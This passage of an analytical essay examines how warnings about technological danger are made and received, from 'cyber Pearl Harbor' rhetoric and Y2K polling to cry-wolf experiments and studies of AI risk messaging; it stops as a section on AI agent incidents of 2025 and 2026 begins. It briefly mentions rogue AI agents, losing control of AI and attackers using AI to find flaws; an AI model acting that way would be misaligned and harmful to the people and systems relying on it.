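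A study that follows one phrase can show who used it and what they meant, but it shows less about officials who gave the same warning in drier words or who disagreed. Lawson and Middleton themselves mention one who disagreed, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, in C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019). Months before the Russian operations, he told Congress that "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat. Some writers were critical too. Brookings' *Pentagon Chief Reveals ‘Classified’ Cyber Threats … That You Read in August*, an op-ed, criticized Panetta's speech because its supposedly declassified facts had been on technology news sites for two months.

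### How a guess became a statistic

In *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1998), George Smith examined the evidence behind the early warnings. The claim that hackers had broken into Defense Department computers 250,000 times in 1995 had by then appeared hundreds of times in magazines, newspapers and reports. The department's information systems agency had received about 500 reports of intrusions, which it multiplied by 500 because it believed that victims reported only 0.2% of intrusions.

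It was reasonable to estimate the total by multiplying the number of reported break-ins, because most go unreported, but the multiplier was doubtful. In the department's test attacks, staff reported about one successful attack in 93. At that rate, 500 reports would imply about 46,500 break-ins, less than a fifth of the published figure of 250,000. Even that would be too high if the reports were unreliable. Kevin Ziese, who had led a well-known Air Force hacking investigation, called the published figure bogus because it included users' mistakes and harmless probes.

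Some official texts repeated jokes as fact. In December 1996 an FBI bulletin sent to 55,000 law enforcement professionals described a virus called "Clinton", which came from a computer magazine's April Fool's column. A Senate-led commission whose members included former intelligence chiefs warned in its report about "Penpal Greetings", a nonexistent e-mail virus said to destroy the reader's disk.

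Someone who accepted all of Smith's scepticism in 1998 would have been right about the 250,000 intrusions but wrong about sabotage by virus. Smith thought viruses were useless as weapons because they spread unpredictably and usually contained errors. If someone did launch a few in a war, he thought, quite likely "no one would notice". The 2012 attack on the Saudi oil company showed that a virus could be used for sabotage.

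### What came instead of the single blow

The hazards behind the warnings were real. Russian hackers cut the power to parts of Ukraine for several hours in December 2015. In 2021 a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, led the operator of the main fuel pipeline to the American east coast to shut it down for several days. Russia's operations around the 2016 American election depended largely on stolen e-mails and propaganda.

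None of this was the attack Panetta had described, in which trains, water and power would fail together and people would die. In December 2020, after Russian spies had entered American government networks through software made by the company SolarWinds, some people said that the cyber Pearl Harbor had happened. Lawson and Valeriano (2020) replied in *The Russian ‘Cyber Pearl Harbor’ That Wasn’t* that "such a grand event would be tough to miss". People were using the label so loosely that it covered espionage, which breaks nothing. In testimony to Congress in 2000, Dorothy Denning, who had assisted Craig Neidorf's defence, proposed a stricter test for the related word "cyberterrorism". *Unpacking cyberterrorism discourse* quotes her as saying that an attack must involve violence against people or property, or at least cause enough harm to generate fear, and that attacks that are "mainly a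 costly nuisance" don't count.

Panetta's defenders can argue that better security prevented the catastrophe. His warning had no deadline, so the lack of such an attack since 2012 cannot disprove it, but each year that passes makes it look less likely that anyone had planned an imminent one.

The paralysis of a national system did come in November 2026, but from a different cause. *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once* (Thompson, 2026) describes how the aviation authority halted every flight in the country on Friday the 13th. Within days, United Airlines had an outage, customers of several banks could not withdraw money, and the National Security Agency lost some of its communications. Thompson blames a growing number of attackers using AI and years of neglected maintenance, but also companies that broke things by rushing out software fixes. Political Wire's *How AI Is Driving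 Mass Tech Outages* (2026) quotes Politico's explanation that AI makes it easier to find flaws in critical systems, and a Financial Times headline that also attributes the outages to the rush to fix those flaws. Y2K repairs had caused similar problems on a smaller scale.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that AI's boosters and its fiercest critics both now expect cyber disruptions to become a way of life. People can check this warning of frequent, tiresome damage much sooner than they could check a warning of a single catastrophe.

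### The argument from interest

The warnings continued even though the evidence was often thin, and many sceptics say this was because the people giving them stood to gain. Smith's example is Duane Andrews, a primary author of a 1997 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The report called for an immediate $580 million investment in computer security research, and Andrews was executive vice president of SAIC, which sold computer security.

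Brito and Watkins extended the point to a network of contractors, agencies and politicians. They compared the cyber warnings with the "bomber gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking them in long-range bombers, and with the case for invading Iraq in 2003. Their colleague Adam Thierer built on their analysis in a paper that set out a general framework for "technopanics", his word for panics over new technology. He describes the paper in Technology Liberation Front's *Cybersecurity Threat Inflation Watch* (2012). He feared that such panics would lead to a "precautionary principle" for information technology, under which innovators would have to prove a product safe before anyone could use it.

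Agencies gain budgets from alarm, campaigners gain members and newspapers gain readers, but sceptics have interests too. Brito, Watkins and Thierer all worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre that also published an earlier paper by Lawson on "cyber doom". Companies that would have to obey new security rules benefit when people think the danger is exaggerated.

A speaker's strong interest in giving a warning can make it almost useless as evidence, but does not make it evidence that the danger is absent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security company would warn of a danger nine times in ten if it were real and eight times in ten if it were not. Its warning would multiply the odds that the danger is real by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If a disinterested expert would give the same warning nine times in ten when the danger was real and one time in ten when it was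 not, the expert's warning would multiply the odds by nine.

Statements that people make against their own interest also deserve more weight. John McAfee's verdict that the Datacrime virus was "a dud" is worth more than his figure of five million infected computers. In other cases, it is sensible to ask for evidence that can be checked. The figure of 250,000 intrusions was discredited by the disclosure that it had started as 500 reports, which would have been just as damaging if the agency had had nothing to gain.

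In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, security analyst James Lewis writes that the question about those who call AI an existential threat is not whether they are right, "since they are not", but why they say it. He suggests motives, including that companies have found that frightening stories win attention. He may be right about the motives, but he supports his claim that these people are wrong mainly with a list of earlier panics.

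*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* is more careful. It applies Thierer's word "technopanic" to AI but grants that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats" and that many critics argue in a levelheaded way. Used this way, the word describes how some people argue and leaves open how large the danger is.

### Companies that warn about their own product

Antivirus firms sold a remedy for a danger that other people had created, whereas the leaders of AI laboratories warn about the thing they sell. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, call this an inverted moral panic. In Cohen's account of moral panics, outsiders such as editors and politicians denounce a group of people, often a marginal one, as a "folk devil". Luccioni and LaCroix argue that alarm about AI comes mainly from chief executives, chief scientists and investors at companies such as OpenAI,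 Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that the folk devil is an imaginary, all-powerful machine.

They think the companies benefit in several ways. Saying that a product could destroy civilisation "implicitly certifies its immense power", which attracts investors. Talk of extinction also distracts from existing harms, such as pollution from data centres and the use of people's work without permission. Strict licensing could keep out smaller competitors, although they say this depends on how the rules are designed. They also object to calling an AI agent "rogue", because the word shifts blame from a company to its software.

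The paper makes an argument about how alarm works but does not count who raises it. Of six alarming headlines it quotes, only two name a laboratory or its chief, and a third cites "researchers". Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge that some of the field's most revered scientists have warned of an existential risk, and that thousands of researchers and policymakers have signed open letters asking for a pause. Many of these people have no AI product to sell.

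Some of the hostility is aimed at real targets. The paper describes activists who threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam and vandalised Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Students have booed mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies. This looks like the ordinary hostility in Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria, except that its targets are mostly powerful. There seem to be two alarms, one about losing control of future systems and one about electricity, jobs and corporate power. The inverted thesis may fit the first, but industry leaders did not start the second, which Luccioni and LaCroix consider largely justified.

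The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when leaders of several large laboratories publicly supported slowing AI development, the Associated Press reported. In the middle of that month, Pitcher (2026) complained in *AI alarmism is all too human* that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry "pops up" to say that it will kill everyone, because scare stories help to bring in investment. Anyone could test the claim about timing by dating the warnings and checking whether they follow dips in coverage, but Pitcher offers no dates.

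The marketing theory cannot help anyone tell a true warning from a false one, because it fits whatever the companies say. Its believers can see self-interest in a call for speed and also in a call for delay. Asking for a slowdown is an odd way to sell something, since it invites regulation and could delay the next product, but believers can answer that delay would protect the companies already in the lead, which may be true. Cormac Herley found the same weakness in security advice that no event could refute.

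Strom (2026) took a middle position that month in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped Doesn't Mean That It Can't Be Dangerous*, dismissing the talk of doom but listing control of information, cyberattacks and economic damage as real dangers. His approach has the advantage of judging each warning separately.

### Gloomy newspapers

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) tested whether alarming news about AI reflects alarm about AI itself. They compared English-language newspapers and other news outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, collecting articles from 12 organisations between January 2022 and September 2024. Their final set had 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 about other subjects. Two language models stated each article's moral in a sentence, reduced the moral to a few keywords and judged whether the article was negative, neutral or positive.

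North American stories about AI used words such as "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation" and "greed" more often than stories elsewhere, and "progress" and "cooperation" less often. They were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. But North American news was more negative in general. The estimated chance that an AI article was negative was 33.1% in North America and at most 14.7% in the other regions. For North American articles on other subjects it was 40.8%, so AI coverage was less negative than the rest of the news there. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for the general tone of each article, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5.0 points.

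That last adjustment probably goes too far. An article may be negative because it warns about AI, so adjusting for tone can remove part of what the researchers wanted to measure. The comparison with articles on other subjects avoids this problem and is more convincing. The two models agreed only moderately on the keywords, though human readers found most of them relevant. The articles also stop in September 2024, before most of the news about AI agents.

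Piper and Pearman advise policymakers not to mistake the prominent stories in their own media for a worldwide judgement of AI's risks. Dismissing a particular warning because it appeared in a newspaper with usually gloomy coverage would be equally mistaken.

### "The new Y2K"

Some critics of AI alarm rely on the record of earlier predictions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) compares a current estimate of a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade with forecasts from the last century. After the First World War, a British prime minister predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and in 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war.

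Such failures are a good reason to distrust people who are certain of catastrophe, but they are weaker evidence against an estimate of 10%. Even if ten independent dangers had each carried a 10% risk, the chance of escaping all of them would have been about 35% (0.9^10). Any list of past extinction forecasts is also biased, because nobody would be left to add a correct one. Lewis's list includes a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. Lewis counts this as a failure because Covid killed 7 million in three years, but the pundit was right that a pandemic was a serious danger.

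Y2K is the most popular comparison, and writers use it to reach opposite conclusions. Noonan's 2023 column, *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, urges people to treat AI "as if this is Y2K, only real". *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids* (Willies, 2026) accepts that the date fault was real but argues that fear turned it into a spending frenzy. It says corporations are now making money from anxiety about AI in the same way. *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (Kenneth Smith, November 2026) also makes the comparison, and its summary line urges the country to modernise "but safely".

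Noonan's premise is wrong, because tests before 2000 had found dangerous faults. Willies is right that the fault was real and partly right about the spending, since organisations probably wasted much of the money.

Y2K's quiet ending gives almost no evidence about how dangerous AI is, because Y2K was a single, well-understood fault with a known date, and nobody was trying to exploit it. The comparison does support a warning that fear of a real hazard can make people pay for protection they do not need.

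*Corporate America's AI Defense Is Starting to Borrow from the 1990s Y2K Effort* (Pethokoukis, 2026) takes up a narrower case, where the parallel is much closer. Companies that expect attackers to use AI have to find and repair flaws in old software, much of it from the same few suppliers, as they did in the 1990s. This time an attacker can look for the flaws they miss, so waiting to fix software until it fails is riskier than it was for a small firm in 1999.

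Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, uses Y2K to ask which convenient decisions about AI could cause similar trouble in 30 years. Federal and industry standards from 1968 and 1971 allowed two-digit years. Computers then became essential to power, banking and telephones, so by the 1990s even people who never touched a computer depended on those choices. This history makes Loeb's question reasonable whether or not the present alarm about AI is exaggerated. His statement that society "successfully met" the Y2K challenge is more debatable, because it leaves out what the success cost.

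### From words to consequences

Loeb also writes about Robert Bemer, a computer scientist who warned about two-digit years in 1971. Bemer advised "extreme caution", and in 1979 he wrote that programs might fail in 2000. His accurate, moderate warnings had little visible effect, whereas the exaggerated warnings of the late 1990s coincided with an enormous repair effort. By then, however, the deadline was approaching and tests were turning up faults, so organisations might have acted at about the same time even if every journalist had been as restrained as Bemer. The repair effort is therefore not good evidence that exaggeration works.

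The effect of Panetta's speech is also hard to judge from the texts alone. The bill he asked for failed in the Senate a month later, and in February 2013 President Obama signed an executive order on cybersecurity instead. Panetta had told his audience that the administration was already considering such an order, so the speech may not have prompted it.

Lawson and Middleton write in C4ISRNET that worry about a cyber Pearl Harbor clouded the country's view of the threat it faced in 2016. They quote Lewis, who said that by concentrating on critical infrastructure the United States had built a "cyber Maginot Line", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. This is an informed opinion and may be correct, but the texts they studied cannot establish it. Confirming it would require budgets, minutes or interviews showing that officials neglected election interference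 because they were preparing for an attack on the power grid.

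## Surveys and experiments on how people respond to warnings

Speeches and headlines show what people heard about a danger, but not whether they believed it or acted on it. Pollsters tracked American opinion on Y2K from 1998 until after the date change. Psychologists and economists have spent much longer testing whether warnings of harm that never happens make people ignore the next warning.

### What Americans expected of Y2K

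In June 1998, Gallup (1998) found about equal concern over Y2K among men and women, richer and poorer people, and those with and without degrees. From December it put the same questions to new samples of about 1,000 adults as the deadline approached. These are some of the results that Gallup (1999) published two weeks before the date:

| Share of Americans who | Dec 1998 | Mar 1999 | Aug 1999 | Nov 1999 | Mid-Dec 1999 |
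|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| had heard a great deal about Y2K | 39% | 56% | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| expected major problems | 34% | 21% | 11% | 12% | 7% |
| thought banking or accounting systems were likely to fail | 63% | 55% | 48% | 38% | 34% |
| had stockpiled food and water, or planned to | 26% | 39% | 36% | 40% | 42% |
| had withdrawn a large amount of cash, or planned to | 31% | 30% | 25% | 25% | 21% |

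As people heard more about Y2K, they became less afraid of it. The polls don't establish why, but Gallup's August 1999 survey found widespread confidence in the preparations of government and big business. Even in December 1998, only 6% of Americans expected disasters that could cost lives, and Gallup put the share at 3% by August. By the end of 1999, the public's forecast was close to that of the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which expected few if any serious disruptions.

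Stockpiling became more common even as fear declined. The 42% figure probably overstates how many people planned to stockpile, because Gallup had read them a list of precautions. When it asked an open question instead, 20% mentioned food, 20% mentioned water, and about half planned nothing. Storing food against an unlikely danger is sensible, since canned food costs little and can be eaten later. Emptying a bank account is riskier, and the share of people who planned to do that fell from 16% to 6%.

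The wording of a question could affect survey results more than months of news. In mid-December 1999, 7% of Americans expected major problems from Y2K. On 28 December, 37% said major problems in the United States were very or somewhat likely, according to Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* (2000). Fear probably didn't grow fivefold in less than two weeks. The earlier question made people choose between major problems, minor problems and none, while the later one let them call major problems "somewhat likely" without expecting them.

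### Credibility after the quiet New Year

In the same poll of 28 December, 59% called the Y2K warnings necessary precautions and 38% called them unnecessary overreactions. Five days later, after the date had passed, pollsters asked 707 adults why there had been so few problems. CBS News' *Poll: Americans OK With Y2K* (2000) reports that 63% credited the time and effort spent on repairs, and 32% said the problems had not been serious to begin with. The questions differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign that people turned against those who had warned them when few problems occurred.

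By January 2024, opinion had reversed. When YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over to choose between two descriptions of Y2K, 68% chose "an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources" and 14% chose "a serious problem which was effectively managed". The wording explains some of the difference. Neither description fits someone who believes, as John Quiggin does, that the fault was real but most of the money was wasted, and that person would probably choose the first. The sample also included people who were five years old in 1999.

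People's memories have probably changed too. In YouGov's survey, 72% of respondents recalled that most other people had been very or somewhat concerned. That was true in December 1998, when 56% of Americans told Gallup they were at least somewhat concerned, but two weeks before 1 January 2000 only 29% were. People seem to remember the peak of concern and forget that it fell before the new year.

Neither poll included a question about whether people would believe the next warning, so neither shows whether computer experts lost credibility. More of YouGov's respondents approved than disapproved of how companies and the government had handled Y2K, which suggests that they did not much resent the money spent.

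Donald MacGregor, a researcher on risk perception, studied the public's reaction in more depth. The National Science Foundation (1999) provided $56,896 for a series of surveys during 1999 on how people's view of a risk changes as new information arrives. The grant summary was written on the assumption that conflicting press reports would leave the public able to "only conclude that the problem is not completely understood". Gallup's figures suggest that most people concluded the problem was under control. MacGregor's chapter *Public response to Y2K* (2003) treats the episode as a case of "risk adaptation" as well as amplification, which fits those figures better. But he planned the surveys for the months before 1 January 2000, when nobody could know whether the warnings would come true.

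None of the polls described here measured trust in computer experts both before and after New Year 2000. New Zealand's 1999 surveys, described in Scoop's *Massive Y2K Survey*, measured how much confidence people had in various sources of information about Y2K, which could have served as the first half of such a comparison. Umpleby wrote at the time that several before-and-after studies were in progress. Without such a comparison, both the common belief that Y2K ruined the experts' credibility and the belief that it did no damage are guesses.

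### The cost-loss rule

People who judge a warning by whether harm followed will call most good warnings exaggerated, because a warning can be worth acting on even when harm is unlikely. Suppose protection costs C, the loss without it is L, and the probability of that loss is p. Someone who acts pays C for certain, and someone who does nothing loses pL on average, so acting is worthwhile when p is greater than C/L.

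If protection costs $10,000 and the loss would be $1 million, the threshold is 10,000/1,000,000, or 1%. An adviser who warns a client each time the chance reaches exactly 1% will see no loss after about 99 of every 100 warnings. A client who acted on all 100 would spend $1 million on protection and avoid, on average, one $1 million loss, which is breaking even. If the chance were 3% each time, there would still be no loss after about 97 of the 100 warnings, but the same $1 million would prevent, on average, $3 million of losses.

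The rule assumes that protection always works. If it prevents the loss only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2%. The rule also ignores credibility. Suppose the client receives five warnings of a 1.2% chance, followed by one of a 10% chance. Obeying each weak warning is worth $2,000 on average (0.012 × $1 million − $10,000), so all five are worth $10,000. Obeying the strong one is worth $90,000. If the weak warnings make the client more than about 11 percentage points less likely to obey the strong one, the adviser should not have given them. So the best threshold depends partly on how much a false alarm reduces trust.

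### False alarms in the laboratory

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did the best-known early work on how people respond to warnings. His basic method was to make people wait for something unpleasant and measure their fear. In one experiment, Hess and Breznitz told 96 people that they would receive an electric shock they could not avoid, and recorded their heart rates over six minutes of waiting. Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984) is devoted to false alarms, which that experiment did not test. It examines the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat and people's chances of protecting themselves. One chapter covers attempts to restore credibility by explaining what caused a false alarm. Later researchers cite the book for the finding that false alarms weaken the response to the next alarm. A slower heartbeat is only indirect evidence of that, since a calm person may still take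 shelter.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, measured decisions instead. Students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and a computer's advice, then decided whether to spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the roads froze. Under the cost-loss rule, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer that followed this rule, and so gave the best possible advice, recommended salt on 45 of the 60 nights. On 29 of those (64%), the advice was a false alarm because the temperature stayed above freezing.

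Other students had a more cautious computer, which recommended salt on 56 nights, 38 of them false alarms (68%). These students trusted the advice less and were less likely to follow it. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes the researchers as calling this the first significant cry-wolf effect in a controlled experiment on weather decisions, though a moderate one.

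Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made the computer less cautious and reduced false alarms to 60%, but it did not significantly improve trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. At 40%, the computer failed to recommend salt on 11 of the 18 nights when the roads froze, and students followed its advice less. Keeping the original threshold and adding the probability of freezing to the advice helped more. Students who saw the probability made better decisions and followed the advice more often, even though they experienced just as many false alarms.

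Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, investigated why probabilities might help. They had 240 students play 100 rounds of a game in which a player could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. Some students saw the probability of a loss in each round, some a recommendation, some both, and some neither. The average probability was 50%, so when protection cost 75 tokens, a player who knew nothing else did best to take the risk. A warning therefore had to persuade players to abandon a sensible habit, and probabilities did this better than recommendations. The recommendation "take the cost" sounds certain, and players believed it less each time no loss followed. Recommendations were better at keeping players to their usual choice when it was right, and giving both had most of the advantages of each.

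A second study found little evidence that explaining how the recommendations worked could replace giving people the probabilities. This is discouraging for experts who hope people will follow an instruction without probabilities once they understand the method behind it.

However, the stakes in both experiments were small, and students learned the outcome within seconds, dozens of times in a row, which is more practice than people get with most real warnings.

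### False alarms outside the laboratory

Tornado warnings provide the closest evidence, because the US National Weather Service issues many of them and records which were false alarms. It counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm rates. Other things being equal, a rise of one standard deviation in the local rate increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. A standard deviation measures how much the rate typically varies from place to place.

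Those are large effects on casualties, but Simmons and Sutter inferred from them that people ignored sirens, without observing anyone do so. They also found that false alarms and short notice were about equally dangerous, so the Weather Service could not save lives by trading one for the other. Forecasters have since moved towards fewer false alarms anyway. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they adopted a higher threshold for issuing a warning and now miss more tornadoes.

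For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 tornadoes or warnings to find out what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to have protected themselves. By the study's estimate, a false-alarm rate ten percentage points higher reduced the odds of taking any action by about 18% (1 − e^(−0.020 × 10)).

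Most of the residents seemed unaware of how often their warnings were wrong. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings at the time were false alarms, yet 65% of those interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"). Their ratings did not predict whether they took shelter and, once the researchers allowed for other factors, were unrelated to the official false-alarm rates. It is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people from sheltering if they had not noticed them. Perhaps false alarms change people's habits even when people don't remember how many there were, or perhaps counties with many false alarms differ in some other way that makes people less likely to shelter. Only 11% of the sampled phone numbers produced an interview, and the researchers urge caution.

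Other studies have found no such effect. In four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that the actual false-alarm rate did not predict protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* found no significant effect of perceived false alarms in a survey of 419 residents of Chiba Prefecture, Japan, after heavy rain warnings in 2023. Trainor and colleagues also list earlier studies of hurricanes and floods that found none. The Japanese survey was small enough to miss a moderate effect, but a small sample cannot explain Lim and colleagues' result. The evidence on tornado warnings therefore conflicts, and it seems unlikely that a few false alarms usually destroy an audience's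 trust.

In some places trust does collapse. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a town whose flood alarm repeatedly sounded for no reason. Each time, the mayor drove up to the evacuation site, waited for residents and found that "nobody's coming up". Whether people keep trusting warnings may depend on what they think caused a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, while 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and some of them spoke of lies. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) advises agencies that being open can reduce scepticism and increase trust in the message and its source.

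False alarms also waste people's time when everyone obeys them. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, at a cost of $2.7 billion a year, or about $11.50 an hour. Warnings for whole counties covered many people the storm could not reach. More precise warnings would have saved much of that time without making anyone less safe.

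### Near misses

A false alarm and a near miss can look alike, since in both cases people expected harm and suffered little or none. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley have shown how easily people mistake a near miss for a success. In an experiment they published in 2008, people rated the manager of a spacecraft project almost as highly when the mission had escaped failure only by luck as when nothing had gone wrong, although the manager's decisions were the same. People who knew about a lucky escape also tended to take more risk afterwards.

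In later work with Matthew Cronin, they found that describing the event differently could reverse this reaction. People who heard that a hurricane had passed without damaging a house tended to feel safer and were less inclined to protect themselves against the next one. Details that showed how close the storm had come to doing serious harm made them more careful. Both descriptions can be accurate, so whoever reports a near miss has a good deal of influence over how people respond.

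One can truthfully report that the Morris worm of 1988 destroyed no files, or that a slightly different worm could have erased them. The second statement is more useful to someone deciding how much to spend on security, because it describes what could happen if someone exploited the same weakness again.

A run of lucky escapes is weak evidence of safety. If each of three near misses had a one-in-five chance of becoming a disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster all three times was 51% (0.8³). But that one-in-five estimate needs evidence. Almost any harmless event could have been a disaster if enough things had been different, so a report of a near miss should specify what would have had to change and how likely that was.

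### Experiments with warnings about AI

Luccioni and LaCroix's complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the existing harms of AI is partly about the public, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested that part in 2025. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more than catastrophe did. This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one risk makes the public worry less about others. The experiments don't show whether talk of extinction takes legislators' time away from existing harms, which is the more serious version of the complaint.

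Another common objection is that describing software as if it were a person misleads people. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans articles about either chatbot models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety tests work and whether it is good for society.

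The choice of language made no substantial difference. With both technologies combined, the results favoured "no effect" on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. The experiment covered a single reading session, so it does not show what years of such language might do. It also did not test the word "rogue", which Luccioni and LaCroix particularly object to.

Another 97 participants, who bring the total to 815, read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including a claim that it may soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the results are if there was a change than if there was none. It was about 147,000 for views of AI's effect on society and 37 for confidence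 in safety testing. The second result is less secure than it looks, because participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading the articles, which may account for some of the change. The result on losing control of AI, the subject of many such warnings, was inconclusive.

Making people more worried is easier than helping them decide what to do. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 500 Americans on warnings about using chatbots for health advice. One group saw only the usual small disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The other groups first worked through a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example of a bad answer. The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a little under half a standard deviation. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining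 why chatbots make such errors had no clear further effect.

Zhou and colleagues had also expected the cards to make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, but average confidence was no higher with the cards (3.85) than without them (3.97), and the difference could easily be due to chance. People who knew more about AI did gain confidence from the cards, while those who disliked analytical thinking lost some. The cards reduced people's preference for chatbots over web search when they had medical questions, but not when they wanted company. Participants did not have to tell good answers from bad ones, so the experiment cannot show whether the lower trust reflected better judgement or just general suspicion. The tornado and salting studies had an advantage here because they involved decisions with a right answer.

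The most dramatic figures come from a survey of people at a public talk, the least representative audience studied. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard about the book's argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Harvard physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same survey before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that their median estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out or permanently disempower humanity, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

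That 20-point increase is partly a result of the answer format. People chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it, which is too few to mean much.

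The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of them did not complete both surveys. Their estimates before the talk were far from typical, since AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. People may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. The survey shows that an hour of argument can change newcomers' views, at least while they are still in the room, but not whether their views became more accurate.

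None of these experiments followed people long enough for a warning about AI to go unfulfilled, so they cannot show whether such warnings damage credibility. Opinion polls could help if pollsters asked comparable samples identically worded questions before and after a widely reported event, such as the incidents involving AI agents in July 2026. The wording must be identical because differences in wording can look like changes in opinion. For example, Gallup's 7% of mid-December 1999 and its 37% of 28 December came from differently worded questions, and comparing them would wrongly suggest that the public had panicked.

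### From weather to rare technological harms

Anyone can judge weather forecasters by their record, checking over thousands of forecasts whether it rained on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. There is no such record for warnings of rare technological harm. If an expert puts the chance of a certain disaster at 1% on each occasion and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, 100 occasions without a disaster shift the odds in the sceptic's favour by a factor of only about 2.5 (0.999^100 / 0.99^100). Nobody has issued 100 comparable warnings about the collapse of a national computer system, and people would disagree about which events to count.

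American tornado warnings also come from a single agency, so people at least know whose record they are judging. Companies, academics, officials and campaigners all warn about computers, and the weather studies do not show whether one speaker's exaggeration damages the others' credibility. Alan Solomon believed that it did after the Michelangelo virus scare, but that was an insider's impression.

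Weather research is therefore a poor guide to the size of the cry-wolf effect for technology warnings. The effect could be smaller than it is for weather, because people forget a single false alarm over many years, or larger, because that alarm is the only one they can judge by. The YouGov poll fits the second possibility slightly better, since most Americans now remember Y2K as an exaggeration.

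The case for stating probabilities carries over better, though not completely. Students in the experiments could learn from repeated results that the probabilities were reliable, which the public cannot do with a rare disaster. But a probability still lets people with different amounts at stake make different decisions. If there is a 2% chance that a fault will stop a computer system, and protection costs $10,000, a company that would lose $1 million should pay for it, but a shop that would lose $50,000 should not, because its expected loss is only $1,000. Telling everyone to act now would be wrong for the shop, and an owner who followed that advice could fairly complain even if the fault was real.

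## AI agent incidents of 2025 and 2026, and how they were checked

Estimating the chance that something will go wrong requires a record of what has gone wrong before. For AI agents, much of that record is companies' accounts of their own products. Several of these accounts made headlines between November 2025 and September 2026, and each served as a warning about what agents could now do. The companies published very different amounts of evidence for them.

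### The espionage report of November 2025

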